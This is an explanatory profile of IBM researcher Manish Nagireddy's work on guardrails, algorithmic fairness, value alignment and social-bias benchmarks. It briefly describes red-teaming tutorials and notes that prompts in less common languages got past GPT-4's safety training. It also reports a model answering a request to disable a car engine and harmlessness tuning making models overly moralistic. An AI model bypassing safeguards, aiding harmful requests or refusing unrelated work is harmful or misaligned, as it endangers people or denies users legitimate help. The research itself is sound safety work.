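# Manish Nagireddy: from algorithmic fairness research to trustworthy AI at IBM Research

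## Education, career at IBM and main collaborators

Manish Nagireddy is a research software engineer at IBM Research and at the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, which IBM runs jointly with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He works on what IBM calls trustworthy AI, which aims to make AI systems fair, explainable, robust and safe. According to his lab profile, he currently develops "efficient and provably capable guardrails", models that detect unsafe input to and output from generative AI. He has also run participatory red-teaming, in which a broad group of people deliberately probes a model for faults. He began by studying algorithmic fairness at Carnegie Mellon University, where he took his degree.

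### Guardrails, error rates and fairness

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents or write code. Developers tune these models to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, but the tuning is imperfect, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model often cannot change it. A guardrail is a separate model that reads the user's prompt, the reply, or both, and flags harm so that the application can block the exchange.

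A guardrail's false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it misses. If an application receives 1,000 harmless messages and 20 harmful ones, a guardrail with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10% catches 18 of the harmful messages but also flags 50 harmless ones. Nearly three quarters of its alarms are therefore wrong. A stricter threshold would catch more harmful messages but raise more false alarms. A guardrail that checks every message also adds its own running time to each one.

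Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people, and of ways to measure and reduce unjustified differences. Nagireddy, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning*, give a standard measure, the statistical parity difference, which is the rate of favourable decisions in the disadvantaged group minus the rate in the advantaged group. If a lender's model approves 45% of applicants in the disadvantaged group and 60% in the advantaged group, the difference is −15 percentage points, and zero would be parity. The measure does not account for whether the applicants would have repaid, which is one reason the field has several competing measures.

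### From Carnegie Mellon to IBM

Nagireddy holds a Bachelor of Science from Carnegie Mellon, with a double major in computer science and in statistics and machine learning. He wrote in a short biography for Underline, a site of conference talks, that he graduated before joining IBM (*Manish Nagireddy*). Neither biography gives his graduation year or his starting date at IBM, and searches found no IBM staff page for him.

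Nagireddy probably moved from Carnegie Mellon to IBM Research between June 2022 and February 2023, judging by the addresses on his papers. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022), written for a conference in June 2022, lists him at Carnegie Mellon. The function composition preprint of February 2023 lists him at IBM Research in Yorktown Heights, New York. Authors sometimes keep the address under which they did the work, so he could have moved a little before June 2022.

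He has the same title in a May 2025 tutorial abstract as in the lab's undated profile. The latest dated evidence of his post is an April 2026 preprint, where his affiliations are still IBM Research and the joint lab, listed under its older name, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab.

On Underline, Nagireddy described his current work as "use-case centered algorithmic auditing and evaluation" of large language models, and said he was especially interested in how notions such as fairness and explainability carry over to language processing. The lab's profile, which is probably later since it uses the lab's newer name, instead gives his focus as guardrails, which have to catch a model's failures while the system is running rather than measure them as an audit does.

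### Collaborators

On 22 November 2025, the computer science bibliography dblp listed 17 distinct works by Nagireddy, counting a preprint and its published version as one. The list omits a 2025 tutorial and predates the April 2026 preprint, so the total is at least 19. Nine people co-authored four or more of these works.

| Collaborator | Shared works, of 19 | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Prasanna Sattigeri | 12 | Researcher at IBM Research and the joint lab |
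| Inkit Padhi | 10 | IBM Research; first author of *Granite Guardian* |
| Pierre Dognin | 7 | IBM Research; co-author on value alignment |
| Kush R. Varshney | 7 | IBM Research; co-author from the 2023 preprint onwards |
| Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy | 5 | IBM Research; co-author from the 2023 preprint onwards |
| Ioana Baldini | 5 | Formerly senior research scientist at IBM Research, at Bloomberg by May 2025 |
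| Erik Miehling | 4 | IBM Research; first author of the conversational maxims paper |
| Subhajit Chaudhury | 4 | IBM Research; an equal contributor to *Granite Guardian* |
| Djallel Bouneffouf | 4 | IBM; last-named author of two works on contextual value alignment |

Sattigeri led the project behind Granite Guardian, IBM's line of guardrail models, according to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*. For the others, except Baldini, the papers give an affiliation but no job title. The table counts a 2024 preprint and a 2025 conference paper on contextual value alignment as one work because they have nearly the same title and the same ten authors. Counting them separately would add one each to the totals for Sattigeri, Padhi, Dognin, Varshney and Bouneffouf.

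A raw count of shared papers overstates how closely co-authors on large teams worked together. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy et al., 2025) has 22 authors, with Nagireddy second and one of five equal contributors. Nagireddy is first author of five of the 19 works, and Baldini is the last-named author on three of those: SocialStigmaQA, a test of social bias in language models, and two tutorials on red-teaming. By that measure, she was a closer collaborator than her total number of papers with him suggests. His other two first-author works are the function composition preprint, whose authors include Ramamurthy and Varshney, and a four-author preprint with Padhi and Sattigeri on a detector for social bias.

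### Teaching a model an organisation's rules

Several of the joint papers from 2024 deal with needs specific to an organisation. Model makers tune their products against harms that most people recognise, such as hate speech, but a bank may also want its chatbot never to mention a competitor's products, and a medical application should not treat the names of body parts as profanity.

In *Alignment Studio*, Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues (2024) proposed a set of tools for training a model to follow an organization's policies. "Framers" turn a policy document into training examples, "Instructors" train the model on them, and "Auditors" test the result and send its failures back for another round. Their example was IBM's business conduct guidelines, a 46-page document containing 306 enforceable policies. When asked what inside information about an IBM venture fund a user could send to a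 brother with a start-up, the untuned model gave a definition of inside information, while the tuned model answered "None" and explained why. Examples like this illustrate the tools' purpose but don't measure how often the tuned model gets a policy right. Nagireddy is tenth of 19 authors, who are listed alphabetically, so his position doesn't indicate how much he contributed.

Measurements came a few months later. Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text*, with Nagireddy fourth of six, automated the whole path from document to tuned model:

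1. Software splits the document into passages.
2. A larger "teacher" model writes questions about each passage and answers grounded in it. The smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, trains on these.
3. The teacher also writes pairs of replies to a question, one faithful to the values in the passage and one that contradicts them. A second round of training teaches the smaller model to prefer the faithful reply.

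The teacher model produced 123,000 examples for the first round and 164,000 for the second from 78 passages in the IBM guidelines. The team then had another language model compare replies from the competing methods in pairs. The fully tuned model won 61.5% of its comparisons on the IBM guidelines, against 52.4% for a model that had trained on the raw text and could also look up a passage. On the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the figures were 64.0% and 49.7%.

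The second round of training seems to have contributed little. Without it, the win rates were 60.3% and 64.9%, well within the reported margins of six or seven points. Letting the tuned model look up a passage made it worse on both documents, and its win rate on the IBM guidelines fell to 39.0%. No people judged the replies, which also weakens the evidence. The team also scored replies by their overlap with reference answers, which came from the same synthetic data as the training examples, so a model could score well by imitating the writing style of the model that generated the data.

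### Conversation, explanation and knowing when not to answer

A language model that judges other models' replies has to distinguish between the standards it applies. In *Language Models in Dialogue*, Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) give a reason to doubt that it can. They started from the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims of conversation, under which a contribution should be suitably informative, truthful, relevant and clear. They added benevolence, meaning that speakers should neither cause harm nor go along with harmful requests, and transparency, meaning that speakers should be open about what they know, can do and are willing to discuss. After splitting the six maxims into specific requirements, they had three open models label 1,000 conversations for violations of 12 of them.

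The models confused one standard with another. In one conversation, a user asked which wires to cut to disable a car engine, and the assistant answered. Llama 3 70B marked the reply as off-topic and gave as its reason that the request might be harmful or illegal. The reply was harmful, but it was on topic. More generally, this model's labels were least accurate for replies it had marked as engaging with a harmful request. Miehling and colleagues concluded that tuning for harmlessness had made the models "overly moralistic" on dimensions unrelated to harm.

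The accuracy figures are based on only 50 human-labeled conversations, and the models are more than two years old, so the size of the effect may well differ today. The paper also assumes a largely Western idea of good conversation, a limitation the team acknowledges. Still, the problem matters for anyone who uses one language model to grade another. The team planned to use the maxims to build small models that detect when a conversation breaks down.

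Nagireddy's part in two other projects is harder to judge because he is the seventh author on both. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) introduced MExGen in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. The method scores each part of a source text by its influence on a model's summary or answer, and they reported that its explanations were more faithful than the models' self-explanations. *The RealHumanEval*, which dblp lists as a 2025 journal article by Hussein Mozannar and nine co-authors, evaluates how well language models support programmers.

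*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026), on which Nagireddy is third of five authors, addresses a different failure, in which a model answers a question that it should have declined. Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues suggest that such a model has often answered a slightly different question from the one the user asked. For instance, a user may leave out a detail and the model invents it. To detect this, the model first writes out its reasoning, then uses that reasoning alone to reconstruct the question it seems to address. Three checks compare the reconstruction with the original, and the system declines to answer if a majority find a mismatch. One of them uses a Granite Guardian model to check whether the reconstructed question has a basis in the original.

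Gourabathina and colleagues tested the method on nine question sets with four open-weight models, measuring how often it correctly decided whether to answer or decline. It beat all five competing methods in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set. Two of the three exceptions were on the Knowledge Crosswords question set. With gpt-oss-120b, the largest model, it was right 76.2% of the time on average, compared with 64.8% for the best competitor. The method needs no retraining, but it requires several extra model calls for each question.

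### Red-teaming tutorials

The talks on record are mostly paper presentations, along with a series of tutorials on red-teaming, a practice AI researchers borrowed from cybersecurity. In red-teaming, people can write prompts meant to draw out harmful replies, or another model can generate them in bulk.

Nagireddy, Bernat Guillén Pegueroles and Baldini gave the first tutorial, DARE to Diversify, to about 30 to 40 people at the data-mining conference KDD in August 2024. *Dare to Diversify*, IBM Research's abstract for the tutorial, argues that red-teaming was too narrow in its targets, methods and participants, and that it should include the people whom the systems directly affect. After a survey of existing practice, the audience tried to break models themselves.

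A second session followed at the AAAI conference in early 2025, and a third at the language-processing conference NAACL that May. For the third, Nagireddy, Feffer and Baldini argued in *DAMAGeR* (2025) for balancing automatic and manual methods. They planned an hour and a half of teaching, an hour of live attacks and a final half hour on what red-teaming cannot fix. Participants were to attack in spells of about 15 minutes, with breaks, because reading harmful text is tiring and can be upsetting.

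The argument for broad participation is that people with different lives think of different attacks. This is plausible, and the abstract cites supporting work, including a study in which prompts in less common languages got past GPT-4's safety training. The presenters reported lively audiences at the first two sessions, but they did not say how many failures were found or compare the results with those of a smaller expert team or an automatic tool. The tutorials are therefore better evidence of what Nagireddy and his co-presenters recommend than of whether a mixed crowd finds more failures.

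## Studies of fairness tools, 2022 to 2023

Before he worked on language models, Nagireddy studied software that developers use to check whether simpler prediction models, such as those that score loan applicants, treat groups unfairly. He co-wrote two papers on the subject at Carnegie Mellon in 2022 and was the second of seven authors on both. His first paper as lead author at IBM, in 2023, was about combining fairness methods.

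### How practitioners use fairness toolkits

A fairness toolkit is a software library with fairness measures and algorithms that reduce bias. Two of the best known are IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn. Fairlearn began at Microsoft Research in 2018 and has been a community project since 2021, according to its *About Us* page. Fairlearn's maintainers released a new version in June 2026, while the latest release of AI Fairness 360 was in April 2024, according to Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions*.

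Deng and colleagues watched practitioners use fairness toolkits on a task, whereas earlier researchers had mostly asked practitioners for their opinions of the toolkits. They recruited people who worked on machine learning products, had encountered fairness problems in their jobs and had never used a fairness toolkit. Each participant first spent 30 to 60 minutes building a model to predict which students needed extra tutoring, using about 650 records from Portuguese secondary schools. The records included grades, sex, and the parents' education and jobs. In an hour-long interview, participants then explored AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, picked one and tried to apply it to their model while thinking aloud. Forty-one people answered the recruitment message, and eleven finished the study.

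The participants wanted four things from a toolkit. Some hoped to learn about fairness itself, and some wanted to start quickly and went straight to a tutorial or example. Ten of the eleven said a toolkit had to fit into the software they already used, and eight remarked on how closely Fairlearn resembles scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library. A few mainly wanted readable code from which to build their own tools. Deng and colleagues saw a tension, because whatever helps a hurried engineer start sooner can also make careless use easier.

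The mistakes they observed suggest that the danger is real. Nine participants identified sex as a sensitive attribute, and seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such attributes. This often fails because other attributes carry the same information. Fairlearn's maintainers give the example of American ZIP codes, which correlate with race, so a model can pick up race without receiving it as an input. None of the seven considered whether a neutral-looking attribute might stand in for a sensitive one.

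The toolkits also influenced which problem people chose to solve. Seven participants had set out to predict a number, but five switched to predicting a category because both toolkits supported that better. The switch could matter for tutoring, because a predicted grade lets a school rank students by need, while a yes-or-no label hides how far below the line a student is. According to Fairlearn's project history, its developers had found that many practical cases involve predicting numbers or rankings. Most participants copied their code from an example, and only one tried to reason about whether the chosen measure or attribute suited the case.

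Besides the interviews, the team ran an anonymous online survey. Of the 71 people who started it, 56 finished at least one section and 21 finished it all, so the number of answers varies by question. Of 39 respondents, 32 said they would be likely to explore a toolkit to learn about fairness concepts, and 14 of 24 said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. Only 5 of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for fairness problems. People who answer a survey about fairness tools probably care more about fairness than the average developer, so the share with such a process may well be lower in the wider industry.

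With only eleven participants, the study can show that a mistake happens but not how common it is. Deng and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and gave participants only about half an hour to explore two unfamiliar toolkits. The short time may have encouraged shortcuts, although participants said they would work the same way in their jobs. Participants also worked alone, on one small dataset. In designing the task, the researchers took for granted that a model was the right way to allocate tutoring, a limitation they acknowledge.

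Nagireddy apparently studied AI Fairness 360, an IBM product, before he worked for IBM, and he seems to have contributed code to it soon after the study. SourceForge's *AIF360 v0.5.0 Release Notes* (2022) credit a first contribution to "mnagired", a username that matches his Carnegie Mellon email address. The contribution made more of AI Fairness 360 compatible with scikit-learn, the library whose style participants had recognised in Fairlearn.

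### Testing a fairness algorithm against a known bias

Participants who copied a method from a tutorial had little reason to think that it suited their data. Whether a fairness algorithm helps depends on how the unfairness arose, and this is hard to check because real data rarely come with an unbiased version for comparison. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, got around the problem by generating their own data. Their method has four steps:

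1. Generate clean synthetic data and set half of it aside for testing.
2. Inject a known bias into the training half, for instance by deleting some of one group's positive examples, such as applicants who repaid their loans.
3. Train one model with a fairness algorithm and another without.
4. Compare both models' predictions with the clean truth.

The last step can reverse the conclusion about an algorithm. In one demonstration, a method that removes correlations with the sensitive attribute seemed to help more as the team injected more bias, but it barely helped on clean data.

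Most of the tests used Equalized Odds, which requires a classifier to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group. A lender would have to approve the same share of borrowers who would repay in each group, and the same share of those who would default. The requirement's usefulness depends on how well the data measure the outcome of interest. Akpinar and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. If a minority group has had less access to care, its members will have lower costs than equally ill patients in other groups. A model could then satisfy Equalized Odds on the cost data while selecting minority patients only when they are sicker than the others.

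The main case study tested a theorem from *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019). Blum and Stangl proved that a fairness constraint can improve accuracy when the training data are biased, although developers often assume that fairness reduces accuracy. Their benchmark is the Bayes optimal classifier, the most accurate rule that the available information allows, which is still wrong about a share η of people in each group. The theorem assumes that this classifier accepts the same share of people in both groups, and that the data are biased by randomly deleting positive examples from the minority, keeping each with probability β. Under these assumptions and one further condition, the Bayes optimal classifier is the most accurate on the biased data among classifiers that satisfy Equalized Odds.

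Randomly deleting minority positives removes the same proportion of those the ideal classifier catches as of those it misses, and it leaves the negatives alone. The ideal classifier's true and false positive rates therefore stay the same, so it still satisfies Equalized Odds on the biased data. Without this constraint, a model could reduce its training errors by rejecting everyone in the minority once enough minority positives were gone. Under Equalized Odds, it would have to reject everyone in the majority too, which usually adds more errors than rejecting the minority removes.

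If r is the minority's share of the population, Blum and Stangl's condition is:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0

The first term is proportional to the extra errors from rejecting everyone in the majority. The second is the equivalent for the minority, and is negative when rejecting them all reduces errors on the biased data. Akpinar and colleagues used a minority share of 0.2 and label noise of 0.4, so the expression comes to 0.08 + 0.12β, which is always positive. In this setting, an unconstrained model would make the fewest errors on the training data by rejecting the whole minority once more than a third of its positives had been removed.

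Their paper prints the condition without the last −η, which gives 0.16 + 0.12β. The omission makes no difference here, since both expressions are positive for every β, but it would matter elsewhere, because the shortened condition holds for any noise level below 0.5 and so excludes nothing. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) later confirmed the original form for equal opportunity, a weaker constraint that equalises only true positive rates, by proving that this constraint recovers the ideal classifier exactly when Blum and Stangl's conditions hold.

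The theorem assumes unlimited data, and Akpinar and colleagues wanted to know how much is enough in practice. They measured agreement, the share of test examples on which a trained model and the ideal classifier make the same prediction. (The paper's formula gives the share on which the two differ, but the text and results use agreement.) The averages below cover 50 runs at each level of injected bias.

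| Training examples | Average agreement with the ideal classifier | Compared with a model without the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.837 | Often worse under little or moderate bias |
| 3,000 | 0.942 | Worse when 20% or less of the minority's positives were missing |
| 30,000 | 0.982 | Better at almost every level of bias |

Akpinar and colleagues concluded that the constraint needs a lot of data, since their model had only seven parameters. The constraint is probably responsible for less of this need than the results suggest. With 40% label noise, even the ideal classifier is right only 60% of the time, so any model would learn slowly. The team also estimated the ideal classifier by fitting a model to the clean data, and at the two smaller sizes that model's accuracy was far below 60%. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from an ordinary shortage of data.

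More data cannot fix the failure that appeared when the two groups had different base rates (the share of each group that the ideal classifier accepts). The team kept the minority's base rate at 0.5 and varied the majority's, with 30,000 training examples and 40% of the minority's positives missing. When the majority's rate was 0.8, agreement in the minority fell to 0.423, worse than tossing a coin. With 40% label noise, the ideal classifier's true positive rate is 0.60 in a group with a base rate of 0.5 and about 0.86 in a group with a base rate of 0.8. This difference violates Equalized Odds even when no data is missing, so an algorithm that enforces the constraint has to reject the ideal classifier.

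This seems a more serious limit than sample size, because real groups often have different base rates. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but cite evidence that some alleged crimes occur at similar rates across groups with very different arrest rates.

Equalized Odds also failed when one group's labels were noisier than the other's. Blum and Stangl had already proved that it cannot recover the ideal classifier when labellers mark some of the minority's positives as negative, but that equal opportunity can under suitable conditions. The sandbox case study did not try equal opportunity, so this failure doesn't rule out other fairness constraints. Missing information did less damage. Agreement mostly stayed above 0.95 when one of the three input features was blank for part of the minority, but dropped to 0.635 when that feature was blank for the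 whole minority.

Akpinar and colleagues recommended the sandbox for research and teaching but not yet for practical decisions, because its simulated biases are much simpler than real ones. They expected it to help students understand where unfairness comes from, but had not tested this.

### Combining fairness methods

At IBM, Nagireddy and colleagues studied whether combining several fairness methods works better than using one. Developers can adjust the data before training, constrain the model during training, or change its decisions afterwards. The team built a tool that chains such methods together. They tested nine combinations on seven datasets, which ranged from 1,000 German credit records to more than 1.1 million American mortgage applications. Several members of the team also maintained AI Fairness 360 or IBM's companion toolkit for explaining models.

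The team measured fairness partly by the statistical parity difference, but most of their results use the corresponding ratio, called disparate impact. If a lender approves 45% of the disadvantaged group and 60% of the advantaged group, the ratio is 45/60, or 0.75. A ratio of 1 means parity, and a ratio above 1 means the model favours the originally disadvantaged group. The two measures can give different impressions when approvals are rare. Rates of 5% and 10% differ by only 5 points, but their ratio is 0.5.

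Stacking methods helped mainly when the model was initially very unfair and the first method had not done enough. For models whose ratio started below 0.6 and was still below 0.8 after the team adjusted the data, adding a constraint during training brought no improvement. Reject option classification, a method applied after training, helped every time. It gives favourable decisions to the disadvantaged group and unfavourable ones to the advantaged group where the model is least certain.

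In other cases, adjusting the data had already brought a very unfair model close to parity, and adding a second method often overshot, leaving the model substantially unfair to the advantaged group. For models that started above 0.6, adjusting the data usually worked well alone, and a second method typically had little effect.

Results were less predictable when the team left the training data unchanged, as a regulation might require. Constraining the training worked reasonably well by itself. Adding reject option classification to one such method improved fairness on the German credit, American income and mortgage datasets, but badly overcorrected on a bank marketing dataset and on one about bank accounts in Africa. Nagireddy and colleagues found no combination that was best on every dataset. Their results suggest measuring fairness after each step and adding another step only if a substantial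 gap remains.

In the detailed examples from these experiments, improving fairness also generally lowered accuracy. The drop was much larger on the income dataset, which required several interventions, than on a dataset about reoffending, which required only one.

The explanations of individual decisions got worse too. The team produced them with LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one prediction to estimate how much each input contributed to it. They then measured faithfulness, which is high when removing the inputs that LIME ranks as important reduces the model's performance most. Faithfulness dropped after fairness interventions. The drop was smallest when the team only adjusted the training data, and it grew as they added steps.

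In one case from the reoffending data, LIME initially indicated that race slightly raised a Black defendant's predicted risk. After the team reweighted the training data, race had more influence and lowered the predicted risk instead. Further interventions strengthened this effect. Age, sex and prior offences each still pushed the prediction in the same direction as before.

The evidence on explanations is thin because the team generated them for only ten randomly chosen people per dataset. Faithfulness is also a mathematical score, and Nagireddy and colleagues note that the final test of an explanation should be whether it works for its intended users, which they had not tested.

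## Measuring and detecting social bias in language models

The fairness measures in the previous section compare decisions across groups, for example the share of each group that gets a loan. A language model mostly produces text, so researchers have to decide which texts count as unfair before they can measure anything. At IBM, Nagireddy led two papers on this problem. One introduces a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models, and the other a detector that flags biased text. Both concern social bias, which is prejudicial or unfair discrimination for or against a person, group or set of beliefs.

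### The SocialStigmaQA benchmark

Bias tests for language models typically cover race, gender and religion. In 2024, Nagireddy, Lamogha Chiazor, Moninder Singh and Baldini published SocialStigmaQA at the AAAI conference, a benchmark that covers 93 stigmas, or attributes that people devalue in a particular social setting. The list comes from research by the psychologist John Pachankis and colleagues and includes depression, old age, facial scars, poverty and a criminal record.

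The team wrote 37 templates by hand. Each describes an everyday situation and ends with a question that the model should answer with "yes", "no" or "can't tell". In one template, a family doctor asks whether to refuse treatment to a new patient, and "yes" is the biased answer. In another, an employer asks whether to hire a candidate, and "no" is the biased answer. The doctor's question looks like this in the benchmark's four styles:

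| Style | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Base | A new patient has asked for treatment. Should the doctor refuse? |
| Original | The same, plus the patient's stigma |
| Positive | The original, plus the doctor's wish to treat as many people as possible |
| Doubt | The original, plus a remark that the doctor is unsure what to do |

The three styles that name a stigma give 93 × 37 × 3 = 10,323 prompts, and the 37 base prompts bring the total to 10,360. The base prompts work as a control, because a model that turns away every patient isn't showing bias against a particular group.

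Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, two open models from Google, gave biased answers to between 45% and 59% of the questions, depending on the wording of the prompt and the method for choosing each next word.

Asking Flan-T5-XXL to reason step by step before answering had a mixed effect. The share of biased answers rose from 5.2% to 42.3% on questions where "yes" was the biased answer, and fell from 69.2% to 53.5% where "no" was. These figures suggest that the model tended to say "no" whatever the question, which looks fair when a doctor asks about refusing a patient but biased when an employer asks about hiring someone. Step-by-step reasoning may have weakened that tendency more than it changed how the model treats stigmatised people. The team was right to vary which answer counts as biased, since a benchmark with only one kind of question would have given the same model a very different score.

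### Is every unfavourable answer biased?

SocialStigmaQA assumes that an unfavourable answer is biased for every stigma in every situation. Its list includes sex offenders, drug dealers and current gang members, along with people who are short or have had cancer. Refusing medical care to any of them would be hard to defend. But an employer who hesitates to hire a drug dealer isn't obviously prejudiced, and it may be reasonable for a model to advise caution.

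This matters a good deal for the overall score, judging by *Identifying Features Associated with Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Language Models* (Gueorguieva and Caliskan, 2025). Gueorguieva and Caliskan ran the benchmark on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) and grouped the stigmas by how people had rated them in Pachankis's research. The models gave biased answers 60% of the time for "threatening" stigmas, which people see as dangerous and largely self-inflicted (a criminal record, for example), and 11% of the time for sociodemographic stigmas, such as old age or being Asian American. The models tended to give more biased answers about stigmas that people had rated as more dangerous, with a correlation of 0.65.

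So biased answers are most common where the label "biased" is most open to dispute. Those answers can still be harmful. HIV is another stigma that people rate as highly dangerous, and rejecting a job applicant for having it is plain discrimination. Gueorguieva and Caliskan also suggest that developers may have worked mostly on bias against legally protected groups, which would be a different reason for the gap. Both explanations could be true. Either way, a breakdown by type of stigma is more informative than one overall percentage.

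*SocialStigmaQA* acknowledges that its list of stigmas is also specific to the United States. For the Japanese version, *SocialStigmaQA-JA* (2025), Iwaki, Kanayama and colleagues at IBM in Tokyo had to adapt the questions to Japanese culture and law as well as translate them. *SocialStigmaQA Spanish and Japanese* (2024) describes similar work for Spanish.

### Results on newer models

Scores on newer models depend heavily on which answers the prompt allows. Gueorguieva and Caliskan removed the "can't tell" option and asked for a yes or no followed by an explanation, because the models otherwise tended to write at length without answering. Biased answers made up 24.6% of the total for IBM's Granite 3.0, 33.5% for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 32.9% for Mistral-7B.

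The scores were far lower when "can't tell" was an option. *SDARE-Bench* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reported an average of 2.37% for eight models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.7-Flash. Seven scored below 2.2%, while Qwen3-8B scored 10%. Mistral-7B scored 1.81%, although the two teams may have used different versions.

The models are so similar that better training can hardly explain a drop from 33% to under 2%. When "can't tell" is an option, a model can avoid the biased answer without giving a favourable one. But the Flan models had the same option and gave biased answers about half the time, so there has probably been real progress too. The low scores show that recent models rarely pick the biased answer when a safe one is available, but they don't show that the models treat people equally.

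Fong and colleagues argue that fixed answers hide bias, and they built a benchmark to test free-form replies about the same 93 stigmas. In one item, a member of a homeowners' association complains about an older board member's repeated questions on login security and wants ways to shut them down. The team trained a classifier on 1,392 expert-labelled replies, then used it to label the rest. According to the classifier, 31.04% of the eight models' replies to a single user expressed or accepted stigma, as did 69.18% of their replies to group conversations.

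Fong and colleagues compare the 31.04% with the 2.37% from SocialStigmaQA, but the two benchmarks measure different things. About two-thirds of the single-user queries already contained stigma, and the models introduced it in only 11 of 2,888 replies to queries without it. Mostly they went along with stigma already in the query. The rate was 69.0% when the user was stigmatising someone else and 12.8% when the user was the target. SocialStigmaQA asks fairly neutral questions, so a model could do well on it and still agree with a prejudiced user.

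In *Expressing Stigma and Inappropriate Responses Prevents LLMs from Safely Replacing Mental Health Providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) used a third format. They gave models short descriptions of people with mental health conditions, then asked survey questions such as whether the person was likely to be violent. Bigger and newer models showed about as much stigma as smaller and older ones. None of these three studies covers the leading commercial models of late 2026.

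### A detector that confused mention with use

In *When in Doubt, Cascade*, Nagireddy, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) wanted a detector that could catch biased replies as a model produces them and was small enough to run with little computing power. Biased text can be polite, so a list of banned words would not be enough. Their example is a person who doesn't want to hire a babysitter with facial scars.

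They built their original detector on BERT, a small language model that classifies text instead of writing it. BERT has about 110 million parameters, compared with billions for a typical chatbot. They trained the detector on about 27,000 texts from four public datasets that people had written or curated. The detector did reasonably well on held-out texts from the same sources, although it wrongly flagged about a third of one set of harmless texts. After deployment, false alarms were a serious problem.

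To find the cause, three of the authors labelled replies from Meta's Llama 2 by hand. Many of the replies that the detector got wrong mentioned a stereotype in order to reject it. "Old people can't learn" asserts a stereotype, while "It is not accurate to say that old people can't learn" rejects it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) had studied this difference between using harmful language and mentioning it. The distinction explained the errors better than the model's long, evasive style, which the three had first suspected.

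Gligorić and colleagues had found the same error in much larger models. GPT-4 misclassified mention as use in 20% of the texts people wrote to counter hate speech, and it classified 8.89% of the texts as hate speech. GPT-3.5's error rate varied by the group under attack, from 14.15% for texts countering hatred of Jewish people to 0.39% for those countering hatred of migrants.

They reduced the problem by explaining the distinction in the prompt, giving examples and asking the model to reason step by step. GPT-4's false positive rate fell from 8.89% to 1.55%, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell only from 80.00% to 77.61%. BERT can't follow written instructions like these, so Nagireddy and colleagues had to teach it the distinction through training data.

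### Synthetic pairs and the cascade

The team used synthetic data, which are training examples generated by a model. They prompted Mixtral, an open language model, for a list of social biases and edited the results into about 50 biases under 12 headings, such as ableism and classism. For each bias, Mixtral generated pairs of statements, one biased and one unbiased. It produced nearly a million pairs in about a day, but most of the texts were duplicates, and removing them left just over 300,000 individual texts.

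The paper's own examples don't quite fit the distinction between use and mention, though it describes each pair as an exact match. One biased statement calls pagans superficial and materialistic. Its unbiased partner describes pagans as having varied values, with some emphasising spiritual growth or social justice, and doesn't mention the stereotype. The prompt called for unbiased statements with no stereotypes, whereas a mention has to contain one. The detector may therefore have learned to recognise neutral descriptions of a group better than rejections of a slur, which could help explain the remaining false alarms.

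The cascade combines the original detector with a use-mention detector, another BERT model that the team trained only on the synthetic texts:

1. The original detector reads the text. If it finds no bias, the text passes.
2. If it finds bias, the use-mention detector reads the same text.
3. If the use-mention detector classes the text as a mention, the text passes. If it classes it as use, the cascade flags it.

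A cascade like this can only remove flags raised by the original detector, so it cannot catch harmful text that the detector missed, and it may let through some that the detector had caught.

### How much the cascade helped

The main test used 5,198 pairs of texts from two public datasets. Each pair contained a hateful statement and a harmless reply countering it, for a total of 10,396 texts. Because every harmless text was a response to hate speech, the test was much harder than ordinary conversation, and false positive rates on everyday messages would probably be lower. For comparison, the team also ran two guardrail models from Meta, Llama-Guard and Llama-Guard-2. The counts below come from applying the paper's rates to 5,198 texts of each kind.

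| Detector | Parameters | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 110 million | 4,283 (82.40%) | 258 (4.96%) | 43.7% |
| Use-mention detector | 110 million | 1,904 (36.63%) | 213 (4.10%) | 20.4% |
| Cascade of both | 2 × 110 million | 1,699 (32.69%) | 432 (8.31%) | 20.5% |
| Llama-Guard | 7 billion | 482 (9.27%) | 283 (5.44%) | 7.4% |
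| Llama-Guard-2 | 8 billion | 95 (1.83%) | 864 (16.62%) | 9.2% |

The cascade raised 2,584 fewer false alarms than the original detector but missed 174 more harmful texts. That is a large improvement overall, although the paper's phrase "minimal impact" understates a two-thirds increase in misses.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the use-mention detector, which did about as well alone as in the cascade. Putting the original detector in front of it removed 205 false alarms but added 219 misses, so total errors rose from 2,117 to 2,131. The paper gives the cascade's average error as 19.84%, which would make it the best of the team's detectors, but the cascade's two error rates average 20.5%, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong. Even if 19.84% is correct, running two models instead of one lowered the average error by only about half a percentage point. With a smaller,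 39-million-parameter base model, the cascade's average error was again slightly higher than that of the use-mention detector alone, at 22.0% against 21.6%.

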